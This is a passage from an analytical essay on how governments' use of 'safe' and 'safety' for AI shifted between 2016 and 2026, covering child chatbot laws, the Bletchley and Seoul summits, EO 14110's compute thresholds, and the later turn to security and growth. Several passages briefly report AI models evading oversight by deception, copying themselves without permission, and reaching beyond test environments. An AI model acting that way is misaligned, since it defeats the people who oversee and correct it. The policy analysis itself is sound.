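The Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". This is a definite demand about rights, and its meaning does not depend on the word "safe" appearing in the resolution.

### Children and chatbots

"Safe" and "unsafe" have more definite consequences in texts about children. Official attention grew quickly in 2025. That September, the US Federal Trade Commission asked seven companies how they evaluated the safety of their companion chatbots. In October, California enacted a law requiring operators of such chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for "child safety protections".

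States went further in 2026. On September 10, California's governor signed a bill known as Adam's Law. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the bill requires a chatbot's operator either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. It was one of several bills he signed to protect children online. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the measures include limits on chatbot sessions.

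New York's law, signed on October 28, makes "unsafe" part of the legal test. It forbids companies to offer "unsafe AI companion features" to minors or to anyone whose age they have not checked. The word "companion" is misleading. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) shows that the definition covers any generative AI that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language. A customer service bot is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else.

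The legislature defined "unsafe" by listing twelve categories of feature. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that they include encouraging self-harm, having lewd conversations with children and pretending to be human. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, adds pretending to be a friend.

Much about this law is old. It is part of New York's General Business Law, and the state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes a wider effort by state legislatures to apply consumer protection law to chatbots. It also reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. In consumer law, a product can be unsafe for a child but safe for an adult,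 such as a toy with small parts. Fearnley and Habli themselves mention toy standards as a case where traditional safety science already recognized a vulnerable group.

Some of the harms also fit the older meaning of "safe". A chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide threatens the teenager's life, and threats to life have always counted in safety science. Calling the chatbot unsafe only requires recognizing that words on a screen can be a hazard.

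The ban on chatbots pretending to be a child's friend addresses a different kind of harm. The chatbot may be working as designed, and the child may enjoy the conversation. Any harm would be dependence or loneliness that builds up over months, and the child may develop neither. A legislator who calls the feature unsafe applies the word to a milder and less certain harm than a toy inspector looks for, which is what vertical creep means.

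The use of "safety" to mean protecting children may have come from outside AI policy. New York's governor presented the law as building on the state's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which regulates social media. The UN resolution mentions "online safety" separately from safe AI. Before chatbots were common, people who regulate websites already used "safety" to mean protecting children from predators, addictive design and disturbing content, and they kept that meaning when they turned to chatbots.

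The child-protection sense of "safe" is mainly an older consumer and internet meaning that has entered AI law, with some vertical widening in marginal cases. It is new to AI documents, since the 2016 reports had nothing comparable under the heading of safety. It also does little to change what "safe" means elsewhere, because New York's drafters followed ISO/IEC Guide 51's recommendation and named the particular features they objected to. Companies would have the same duties if the drafters had written "prohibited" instead of "unsafe".

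### Should "safe" be broad?

The case for a broad meaning is partly about what deserves protection. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint, argued in the journal *Science* that unrestrained digital technology serves the pursuit of money and influence, which harms human rights, justice and democracy. They concluded that making advanced AI safe requires reducing the dangers to those values as well. That autumn Lazar helped organize a meeting of AI safety researchers and specialists in fairness and accountability, which Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes.

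In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, similarly asked its own government for an "expansive" official definition of safety that would cover accidents, misuse, structural harms such as the erosion of democratic institutions, and supply chain harms such as poor working conditions. The institute counted a discriminatory hiring algorithm as an accident, along with a self-driving car crash. In both cases, the system does something its developers did not want.

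*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the history of car safety to argue for widening the meaning of AI safety. Its title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on cars, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and to AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy. Nader changed the car industry's idea of safety to focus on reducing harm to occupants and pedestrians. The paper calls for AI safety to focus similarly on harms that already fall mainly on marginalized communities. The precedent shows that a campaign can change what an industry considers its responsibility. It is less helpful for deciding which harms to include, because Nader wanted to protect people from death and injury, which were already understood as harms.

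In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI. They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. They reject both the definition that limits the field to catastrophes and the one that makes it a branch of engineering, because a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult. With a broad definition, people would have to compare efforts to reduce harm on their merits and could not dismiss some of them as belonging to another subject.

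Critics of the broad meaning reply that it groups problems with little in common. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that "having AIs not kill everyone" and having banks use AI to make fair loans need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute suggested more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

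Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, compares AI with workplaces. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects workers from physical harm, and he asks readers to imagine it also handling discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency could do all of these jobs well. He also worries that disputes about "woke" AI could damage work on the risk of biological weapons if both were called safety.

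These are good reasons to divide the work, but they do not settle what the word "safety" should cover. A hospital can use "patient safety" for both infections and falls and still have different people deal with each. Fearnley and Habli see an advantage in a broad concept, because a developer who calls a system safe then has to specify which harms that covers. They also mention a drawback, "safetywashing", in which companies present general improvements in a model as progress on safety, which is easier to do the vaguer the word is.

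The philosopher John Tasioulas is a less committed critic of this widening than short quotations suggest. Commenting on the Bletchley Declaration in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), he complained that it stretched "safety" to include human rights and development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". But he also hoped this was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive, and added that perhaps the organizers had wanted a politically neutral word that different factions could accept. On the same page, reacting in the same week, his Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite objection, that the summit defined safety too narrowly.

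Nelson told Albergotti that "AI safety" had always been a broad term, that it came from academic researchers and from the "trust and safety" teams that deal with abuse on internet platforms, and that the British government had narrowed it. Albergotti, by contrast, writes that for most of the previous decade the term belonged to a small group worried about catastrophe. Nelson cited a speech that Vice President Kamala Harris gave on November 1, 2023, as evidence of American policy. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, quotes Harris's definition, which covers "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

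Albergotti and Nelson are probably each right about the people they have in mind, but neither history matches the government's early texts. In 2016 the White House discussed fairness separately from safety, which does not fit Nelson's "always". Its research plan covered self-modifying software only in a closing paragraph, which does not fit Albergotti's version. In federal documents, the broad meaning seems to have been added later.

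The budget office's 2024 memo gave rights strong protection without relying on the word "safety". If a rights-impacting system could not meet the minimum requirements, the agency had to stop using it, just as it would a safety-impacting one. Lazar and Nelson's case is therefore weakest where the rules list rights explicitly, and strongest where a government creates a body or a budget for "AI safety" and nothing comparable for rights.

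## The case that safety came to mean preventing catastrophe

The case for a narrower meaning starts in the autumn of 2023, when the British government launched a body for "AI safety" and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. On this account, officials who wrote about "AI safety" from then on mostly meant preventing mass harm from frontier models, and they usually put bias, privacy and jobs under other headings.

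The meaning of "safe" narrowed in large part because the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park focused on frontier AI. Five days before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) announced that it would focus on risks from frontier AI "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) likewise gives the summit's purpose as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI". A program that screens job applicants or predicts sepsis is not usually a frontier model, so most of the systems that the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* raised concerns about were off the agenda before anyone at Bletchley had discussed which harms count.

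### How the Bletchley Declaration ranks harms

The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration used the adjective "safe" broadly. They wrote in the opening paragraph that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which is the kind of language Tasioulas complained about. They used the noun "safety" more sparingly. The phrase "safety risks" occurs twice, both times about frontier AI. On housing, employment, education and justice, the governments wrote of "significant risks" and listed safety among the things that needed attention, along with fairness, bias mitigation and privacy.

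The governments called the everyday harms "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them, but a paragraph later they called understanding the risks of frontier AI "especially urgent". They welcomed work already under way on everyday harms in other forums, while for frontier AI they set an agenda for themselves of shared research, safety testing and risk-based policies. They also gave the developers of unusually powerful systems "a particularly strong responsibility" for making those systems safe.

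They were worried about deliberate misuse and the loss of human control, especially where models can help with cyberattacks or biotechnology. But they also mentioned disinformation, which need not kill anyone. And in a background paper for the summit, the UK government said the "overarching risk" was a loss of trust in AI that would permanently deny people its benefits. That worry is more about adoption than mass casualties. The government also acknowledged in the paper that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated.

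Bletchley clearly narrowed the systems covered by "AI safety" to frontier models. It also narrowed the harms to catastrophes, but less completely, and the evidence for this is weaker.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced three texts in two days. In one of them, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They wrote nothing about catastrophe, but they would have had no reason to name inclusivity separately if they thought safe AI already meant inclusive AI.

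The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union set out what each heading covered in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Human rights and vulnerable groups come under "Inclusivity", and AI's environmental footprint comes under "Innovation". The "Safety" part opens with "the full spectrum of AI risks" and principles that include privacy and accountability, but four of its six paragraphs then deal with frontier models. The ministers gave two examples of a "severe" risk: a model that can meaningfully help people outside governments make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

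The word "accidents" appears only once in the statement, under "Inclusivity", in a sentence about AI protecting people from them. This would seem strange to an aircraft engineer, for whom safety means preventing accidents, and it is probably the best single piece of textual evidence that the meaning of "safety" had changed.

The British and South Korean governments had meanwhile secured voluntary promises from sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks". More organizations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

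Under these promises, a company first sets a threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable, such as a model being able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. It tests its models before release, and where appropriate during training, to see how close they are to the threshold. If a model crosses it, the company adds protections, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or guarding it against theft, and estimates the remaining risk. If the company cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

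This reasoning is familiar in engineering, where ISO/IEC Guide 51 also treats safety as keeping risk within what is tolerable, but the kind of harm that triggers action has changed. A model that rejects qualified job applicants would trigger none of these steps unless its developer chose to call that risk severe. The companies covered other matters, such as labels for AI-generated images and research on "societal risks", in a separate paragraph of good practices that has no thresholds.

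Not every signatory read the promises as being about catastrophe. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, as saying that since Bletchley the industry had increasingly focused on the most pressing concerns, such as misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans involved. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcoming the promise to halt models that "present extreme risks".

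### Executive Order 14110 and the number 10^26

Biden signed his executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. Its first principle covers both reliability and dangers to national security, and links them through testing. The order calls for reliable, repeatable evaluations, before and after release, to find both malfunctions and dangerous abilities.

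The order has separate principles for civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. The paragraph on consumers warns of mistakes that could "jeopardize safety or rights", which treats the two as different things. The order as a whole is therefore not mainly about catastrophe. The claim that "safe" had narrowed depends on the part that put duties on companies.

That part applies to what the order calls a dual-use foundation model. Such a model is trained on broad data, usually without human labels, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples:

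- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model falls under the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from exploiting "the relevant unsafe capabilities". Here a capability is unsafe in itself, whereas in the engineering sense safety depends on the conditions of use. A model that follows every instruction correctly could be the most dangerous kind, because someone planning a poisoning would want accurate answers.

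The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing such models. A company had to describe its training plans, who held the finished model's weights (its parameters), how it protected them from theft, and how the model performed in adversarial tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on those tests, companies were to report any they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, on influencing real or virtual events, and on whether the model could replicate itself. These requirements appear under the heading "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", but none of the listed tests is about whether the model gives correct answers. The order's general definition of adversarial testing is wider and includes looking for discriminatory outputs.

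Officials also needed a way to tell which models counted before anyone had tested them. The order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and set a default in the meantime: a model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations. An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. The order also required owners to report large computing clusters, defined partly by a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second. Dividing one number by the other shows how big the training threshold was:

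10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds

A company with a cluster just large enough to report would reach the model threshold after running it at full speed for a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Computers never sustain their theoretical maximum, so at a more realistic 40 percent, it would take 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, which the same cluster would reach at full speed in under 17 minutes. The drafters presumably thought that a specialized biological model could be dangerous at a much smaller size.

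The number is useful because a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude measure of danger, because a model trained with slightly less computing, or with a better method, might be just as capable and escape the default rule. More important for the meaning of "safe", the threshold left out the harm that small programs can do. For years, a city could use a small, biased program to decide where to send police without coming near 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to see how well the reporting rule worked.

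### Was any of this new?

Seven years earlier, the federal *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (NITRD, 2016) had used "safety" in much the same way. The closing paragraph on software that rewrites itself is headed "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The plan calls for research on systems that monitor themselves for departures from their designers' goals, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, methods of inferring what users value, and values that provably survive self-modification. A footnote cites a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk", meaning risk from artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks.

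A government document therefore used "safety" in the catastrophic sense in October 2016, but only at the end of a chapter. The reason is in the companion report published that month. The National Science and Technology Council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It described machines escaping human control and leaving people "extinct at worst", called this a long-standing subject of science fiction, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

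The council also argued that the right policies for the near future were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified, because the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on present ones while funding some longer-term research. On that view, a government does not need to choose between the engineering sense of "safety" and the catastrophic one.

Some people who feared catastrophe welcomed the council's report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI smarter than people, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). The page also collects some of the responses to the White House's request for comments, in which opinion was divided. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford asked for research on ensuring that people can interrupt a system that might resist being stopped. Ryan Hagemann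 of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belong in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Stephen Smith, writing for a professional association of AI researchers, asked for a discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that losing control of an AI is "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system.

The reporting rule of 2023 is hard to reconcile with the council's argument. A government worried only about biased captions or clumsy robots would not ask companies whether a model can replicate itself, or set a threshold at 10^26 operations. By then the two sets of fears called for different policies, and the White House adopted one that makes sense mainly on the more alarming view. The catastrophic sense of "safe" was not new in 2023, but it had gone from a topic for researchers to a reason for imposing requirements on companies.

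### The objection from safety engineers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh think the narrower meaning did damage. If AI safety is about existential risk, they argue, people who work on it from other angles may feel excluded, and the public may overlook ordinary problems. They also worry that people who doubt the predictions of extinction may come to resist safety measures in general.

One review of AI safety research searched two academic databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. It found 2,666 papers in the databases and 117 through the references, then cut these to 383 after screening and reading. It sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, which cause models to fail on messy or unusual data. Others covered attacks, unsafe exploration by learning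 agents and poor monitoring. Most of this work would have fitted easily into the 2016 research plan.

The result describes research, but it cannot show that anything was crowded out. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished their search on November 1, 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so the papers they found predate any later change in how officials used the word. The number of papers had been growing since 2016, which one would not expect if the subject were being pushed aside. The search also favored engineering because its terms included "robust," a common word in machine learning, although the reviewers discarded papers that were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI. They acknowledge that they left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extreme risk takes place.

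Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, make a harsher version of the complaint in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering, including "safety case" and "red-teaming", while replacing its strict methods with vague ones. They say talk of existential risk and of an arms race with China then serves to justify putting AI quickly into military systems that would fail the older tests.

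Their model of how to do it properly is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later asked how safe a reactor needs to be. Starr distinguished the size of a risk, which engineers estimate, from the amount of risk a society will accept. He thought that in a democracy the engineers' role ends with the estimate, and the public and its representatives decide what to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit comparable to the normally accepted risks of daily life, about 100 deaths per million people per year.

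The Seoul commitments look weak by that standard. They contain no number, and each company sets its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors" such as its home government. The people who build the product are deciding how much danger everyone else should tolerate, which Starr said engineers should not do. Ministers at Seoul also planned to develop their own thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presents this as the first agreement of its kind. But the ministers promised only to aim for proposals before the next summit, and to work on them with the companies.

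Khlaaf and Myers West also borrow Starr's distinction between individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, and societal risk, the chance of one event that kills many. Suppose a medical chatbot gives bad advice that kills one patient in each of 500 towns, and a cyberattack on a water system also kills 500 people, all in one city. A company that wrote its thresholds with the Seoul ministers' examples in mind would watch for the attack but might well miss the chatbot deaths. Starr thought democracies weigh both kinds of risk, while autocracies and armies give too much weight to large events.

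This is the most serious criticism of the catastrophic sense, and it does not depend on extinction being far-fetched. The part about motives is less convincing, at least for these documents, because the Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no call for faster adoption of military AI. The older methods also remained in government. NIST published its framework, with the engineering definition of "safe", in the same year as Bletchley.

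### The reply that the hazards are new

Defenders of the narrower meaning can answer that officials changed their priorities because AI became more capable. In 2016 the council saw a wide gap between the AI of the day and general AI. By 2023 a single model could write software and discuss biochemistry. On this view, a government that still worried mainly about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase would have been negligent.

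Later events support this answer, especially for cyberattacks. In 2023 Biden's drafters listed automated discovery of software flaws as something a model might do. Defense One (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, had prompted government discussions about how quickly advanced AI can find vulnerabilities across networks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had added to the concern. The administration that had revoked Biden's order changed its approach in response. Officials with no attachment to the politics of Bletchley had come to worry about one of the same hazards, which makes it difficult to dismiss that worry as a fashion among people who fear extinction.

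The evidence is weaker for biological weapons and for loss of control. The research plan's attention to confining systems under evaluation looks less speculative now that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, but those incidents were far from catastrophic.

The ISO/IEC definition of safety already covers harm to health on any scale, so new hazards do not by themselves require a new meaning. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that engineers must adapt their methods when a technology brings new hazards. They disagree with the companies about who decides what risk is acceptable, and on what evidence. Defining safety as preventing catastrophe adds to the ISO/IEC definition mainly by covering cases where people lose control of AI but nobody is hurt.

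### Where the meaning stands now

The narrower meaning has been most consistent in the term "frontier safety". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit, describes them as policies for handling "catastrophic risks from advanced AI" and gives no sign that readers might expect the name to mean anything else. The scores were poor. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every point would have reached 54 percent, three times the median, and many promises were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

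The International AI Safety Report is a less clear example. It also came out of Bletchley, and a minister told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead it as a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit as a scientific report on "the Safety of Advanced AI", and later editions have the shorter, broader title. Lin and colleagues found that the 2025 edition defined safety broadly enough to include many kinds of misuse.

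*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) already cites the 2026 edition for the statement that frontier AI "poses significant safety risks". Its examples, which come from other research, are tools for deceptive or harmful content, offensive cyber capabilities, and biased outputs that make inequality worse. Only the cyber capabilities would have fitted easily among the severe risks named at Seoul. "Safety" here is still about frontier models, as it was at Bletchley, but it is not limited to catastrophe and may never have been.

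The American government now handles part of the same subject under the word "security". The order Trump signed in June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials will identify these models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Biden's order identified such models by the number of operations used to train them, and described its purpose as both safety and security.

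## The case that security and growth replaced safety

In June 2025 the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, wealthy democracies, issued a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, sees the omission as part of a wider change. He argues that democratic governments used to weigh AI's dangers against its benefits and now write mostly about prosperity and faster adoption.

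Kraus writes about attention to risk, and a government can lose interest in safety without changing what the word means. His account is relevant to semantic drift in a narrower way. If officials stopped writing about bias and misinformation but kept writing about hackers and weapons as "security", the mix of senses in government documents changed without anyone redefining a word.

### G7 statements from 2016 to 2025

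The G7 is a useful example because the same governments issue statements almost every year, although the host changes. Kraus finds the early ones enthusiastic. A 2016 declaration encouraged research on AI and robotics, and in 2017 ministers wrote that AI could "bring immense benefits to our economies and societies". The leaders' Charlevoix vision of 2018 was also hopeful, but in it they promised to encourage companies to deal with "security, safety, gender and other biases and potential misuse". They listed safety alongside security and bias, so they do not seem to have used the word to cover all of AI's risks.

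Concern grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. During Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 used a voluntary code of conduct to ask developers of advanced AI to test their models for biological threats and the ability to self-replicate, and to invest in cybersecurity and safety research. In 2024, the G7 leaders invited Pope Francis, who called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. That year, G7 ministers also wrote a plan for bringing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" into workplaces.

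The 2025 statement, on "AI for Prosperity", consists largely of promises to adopt AI faster, meet its demand for electricity and help small businesses use it. The leaders' two main worries were the strain on power grids and the "risks of disruption and exclusion from today's technological revolution". The second is partly a fear of having too little AI. Kraus found no mention of deepfake fraud or AI-assisted biological threats, so the topics changed as well as the vocabulary.

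A statement about prosperity might not be expected to mention pathogens, so comparing it with a code of conduct for developers exaggerates the contrast. But Kraus has a good counterexample. The G7's 2024 paper on AI and tourism included several pages on potential risks, although tourism is not a particularly dangerous subject.

Kraus's examples from other bodies are more mixed. NATO's 2025 plan for adopting new technology accepts "some acquisition and procedural risks", which he reads as a greater tolerance for the risks of AI. But a procedural risk in military purchasing may be closer to wasted money than to an unsafe weapon. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, AI companies signed a pledge to limit the risks AI poses to elections, and nobody replaced it when it expired at the end of that year. Kraus also lists work that continued, such as new state laws, testing standards from ISO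 and the IEC, and the International AI Safety Report. He calls these increasingly the exception but does not count them.

### Why governments changed course

Kraus offers four explanations. The first is the second Trump administration, which distrusted international rules and was willing to use tariffs against foreign measures that hurt American technology companies. This gave leaders who wanted calm relations with Washington a reason to avoid the subject. The second is competition with China, which intensified in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and Nvidia's shares had record losses. Countries behind both powers also worried about competing, because the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent.

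He also points to lobbying by AI companies and to the technology's success. By mid-2025 OpenAI claimed more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, and Ukraine said that a drone fleet that used AI and was worth less than $250,000 had done $7 billion of damage to Russian aircraft. Ministers could now see commercial and military results, whereas in 2023 they had heard mainly predictions.

France provides the best evidence for separating these causes. In 2022 it proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models. In June 2023 the French company Mistral, which builds such models, raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that the costs of complying with the act "could kill Mistral". Late that year France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models and asking for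 voluntary self-regulation.

All of this happened about a year before Trump won the 2024 election, so his return to office cannot explain it. The sequence of events fits industry pressure much better, but lobbying may not have changed the government's position, since President Emmanuel Macron had supported technology companies for years.

The French case also complicates Kraus's account of the G7. France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration and helped write the G7's code of conduct in the same few months that they argued against binding rules. Judging them by their declarations would date the change to 2025, more than a year late.

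Kraus, who used to work at the Center for AI Policy, plainly regrets the change, but he concedes that it has advantages, because early rules can fit a technology badly. For example, a law might require one round of tests for every model above a computing threshold, but those tests would miss later changes if future models keep improving while people use them.

### Paris and Washington in 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's order on AI. The new order makes it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also calls for AI systems free of ideological bias and engineered social agendas. The policy statement doesn't mention safety, and the word "safe" appears only where the order gives the title of Biden's order.

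Vice President JD Vance took the same message to the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Kraus quotes his criticism of "hand-wringing about safety" and his warning that restrictions would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Vance also said that not all safety concerns would be dropped.

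By contrast, the summit's own statement still uses the word "safe", although one commentator joked that Paris was the "AI Anti-Safety Summit". In the copy held by the Council of the EU, the signatories praise an open and inclusive approach that would make AI "human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and in the same sentence they stress the urgency of narrowing inequalities between countries. "Safe" had become one adjective in a long list, much as in the UN resolution of 2024. The signatories also commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on AI safety.

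The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain's wish for more on security supports that part of the account. Its refusal is weak evidence of hostility to the word "safe", because it did not cite the word as a reason.

In July 2025 the White House published the AI Action Plan that Trump's order had called for. According to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*, the plan's central claim is that winning the AI race is both a national security and an economic imperative. One section is titled "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and Kraus quotes a line from it that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan also states that too many international efforts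 have promoted burdensome rules or "cultural agendas".

America's AI Action Plan still addresses dangerous AI, but it describes the dangers as national security risks. It asks the government to evaluate frontier models for these risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Biden's 2023 executive order listed nearly the same hazards under the heading of safe and reliable AI.

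### The proposal to edit the NIST framework

The plan recommends that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST was still working on the revision, so organizations were still using the text that the White House wanted to change.

The deletions would affect some advice about managing risk. For example, the framework asks organizations to prioritize workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they identify and measure risks, on the grounds that a more varied team will notice more problems. A company that dropped this advice might overlook a hazard, but the deletions would not change NIST's definition of "safe".

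So the proposal is a good example of a dispute about which harms a government document on AI may name, but a poor example of security replacing safety. "Safety" had already acquired a political meaning in that dispute.

### Why some conservatives came to distrust the word

In April 2025 Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accused an AI policy nonprofit of pushing "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched what he called Biden-era censorship about race and gender. Kraus takes this as a sign that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policies.

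One of the two complaints is about speech. In Paris, Vance agreed that the internet should be a safe place, but said that protecting a child from a predator is quite different from stopping an adult from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation. He was criticizing European rules for online platforms, where "safety" had long included removing harmful posts. A conservative who believed platforms had used those rules against people like him would have little reason to trust a new "safety" policy for chatbots.

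The other complaint is that developers build political views into their models. Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal agencies cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. According to the order, this happened because developers put diversity ahead of accuracy. On that view, a change meant to make the model less harmful made it less reliable, which would count against the model's being "safe" in the engineering sense.

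The documents give the critics some support. Britain's AI Safety Institute originally planned to study bias and misinformation, and Kraus acknowledges that misinformation, diversity and climate change all appear in the G7's code of conduct. People who argue that safety should include justice can hardly complain when an opponent reads a view of justice into the word. They adopted the social-harm sense to protect more of what they valued, but it gave their opponents a reason to reject the whole vocabulary.

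The White House kept some work on AI risk, however. The Action Plan kept the tests for weapons, and Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for the protection of children. Kraus feared that the White House might treat every discussion of AI risk with suspicion because a few topics were politically sensitive, but work on bias and misinformation most clearly lost official support. It is therefore more accurate to say that the United States dropped one group of harms from its agenda than that it dropped safety altogether.

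### The New Delhi declaration

Governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 for the fourth in a series of summits that, according to TIME, began as a place to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The final declaration, AI Impact Summit (2026), does not contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm".

The declaration has seven parts, on subjects such as access to computing, economic growth, science and job skills. The passage closest to safety is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, the participants call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to trust and to economic benefits, and recognize "the importance of security in AI systems". They favor voluntary measures led by industry and policies that "enable innovation". They do not explain what AI should be secure against. "Security in AI systems" suggests protection from attackers, but it could also mean that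 the systems should work dependably.

This is the strongest textual evidence for the account. Eighty-seven countries endorsed the text, including China, Russia and Iran, as did the European Union and a UN agency for rural development. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that all the G7 countries endorsed it. The article also describes the growth side of American policy at the time, which included a program to bring partner countries' leading AI firms into American export packages and a "Tech Corps" within the Peace Corps to help with deployment.

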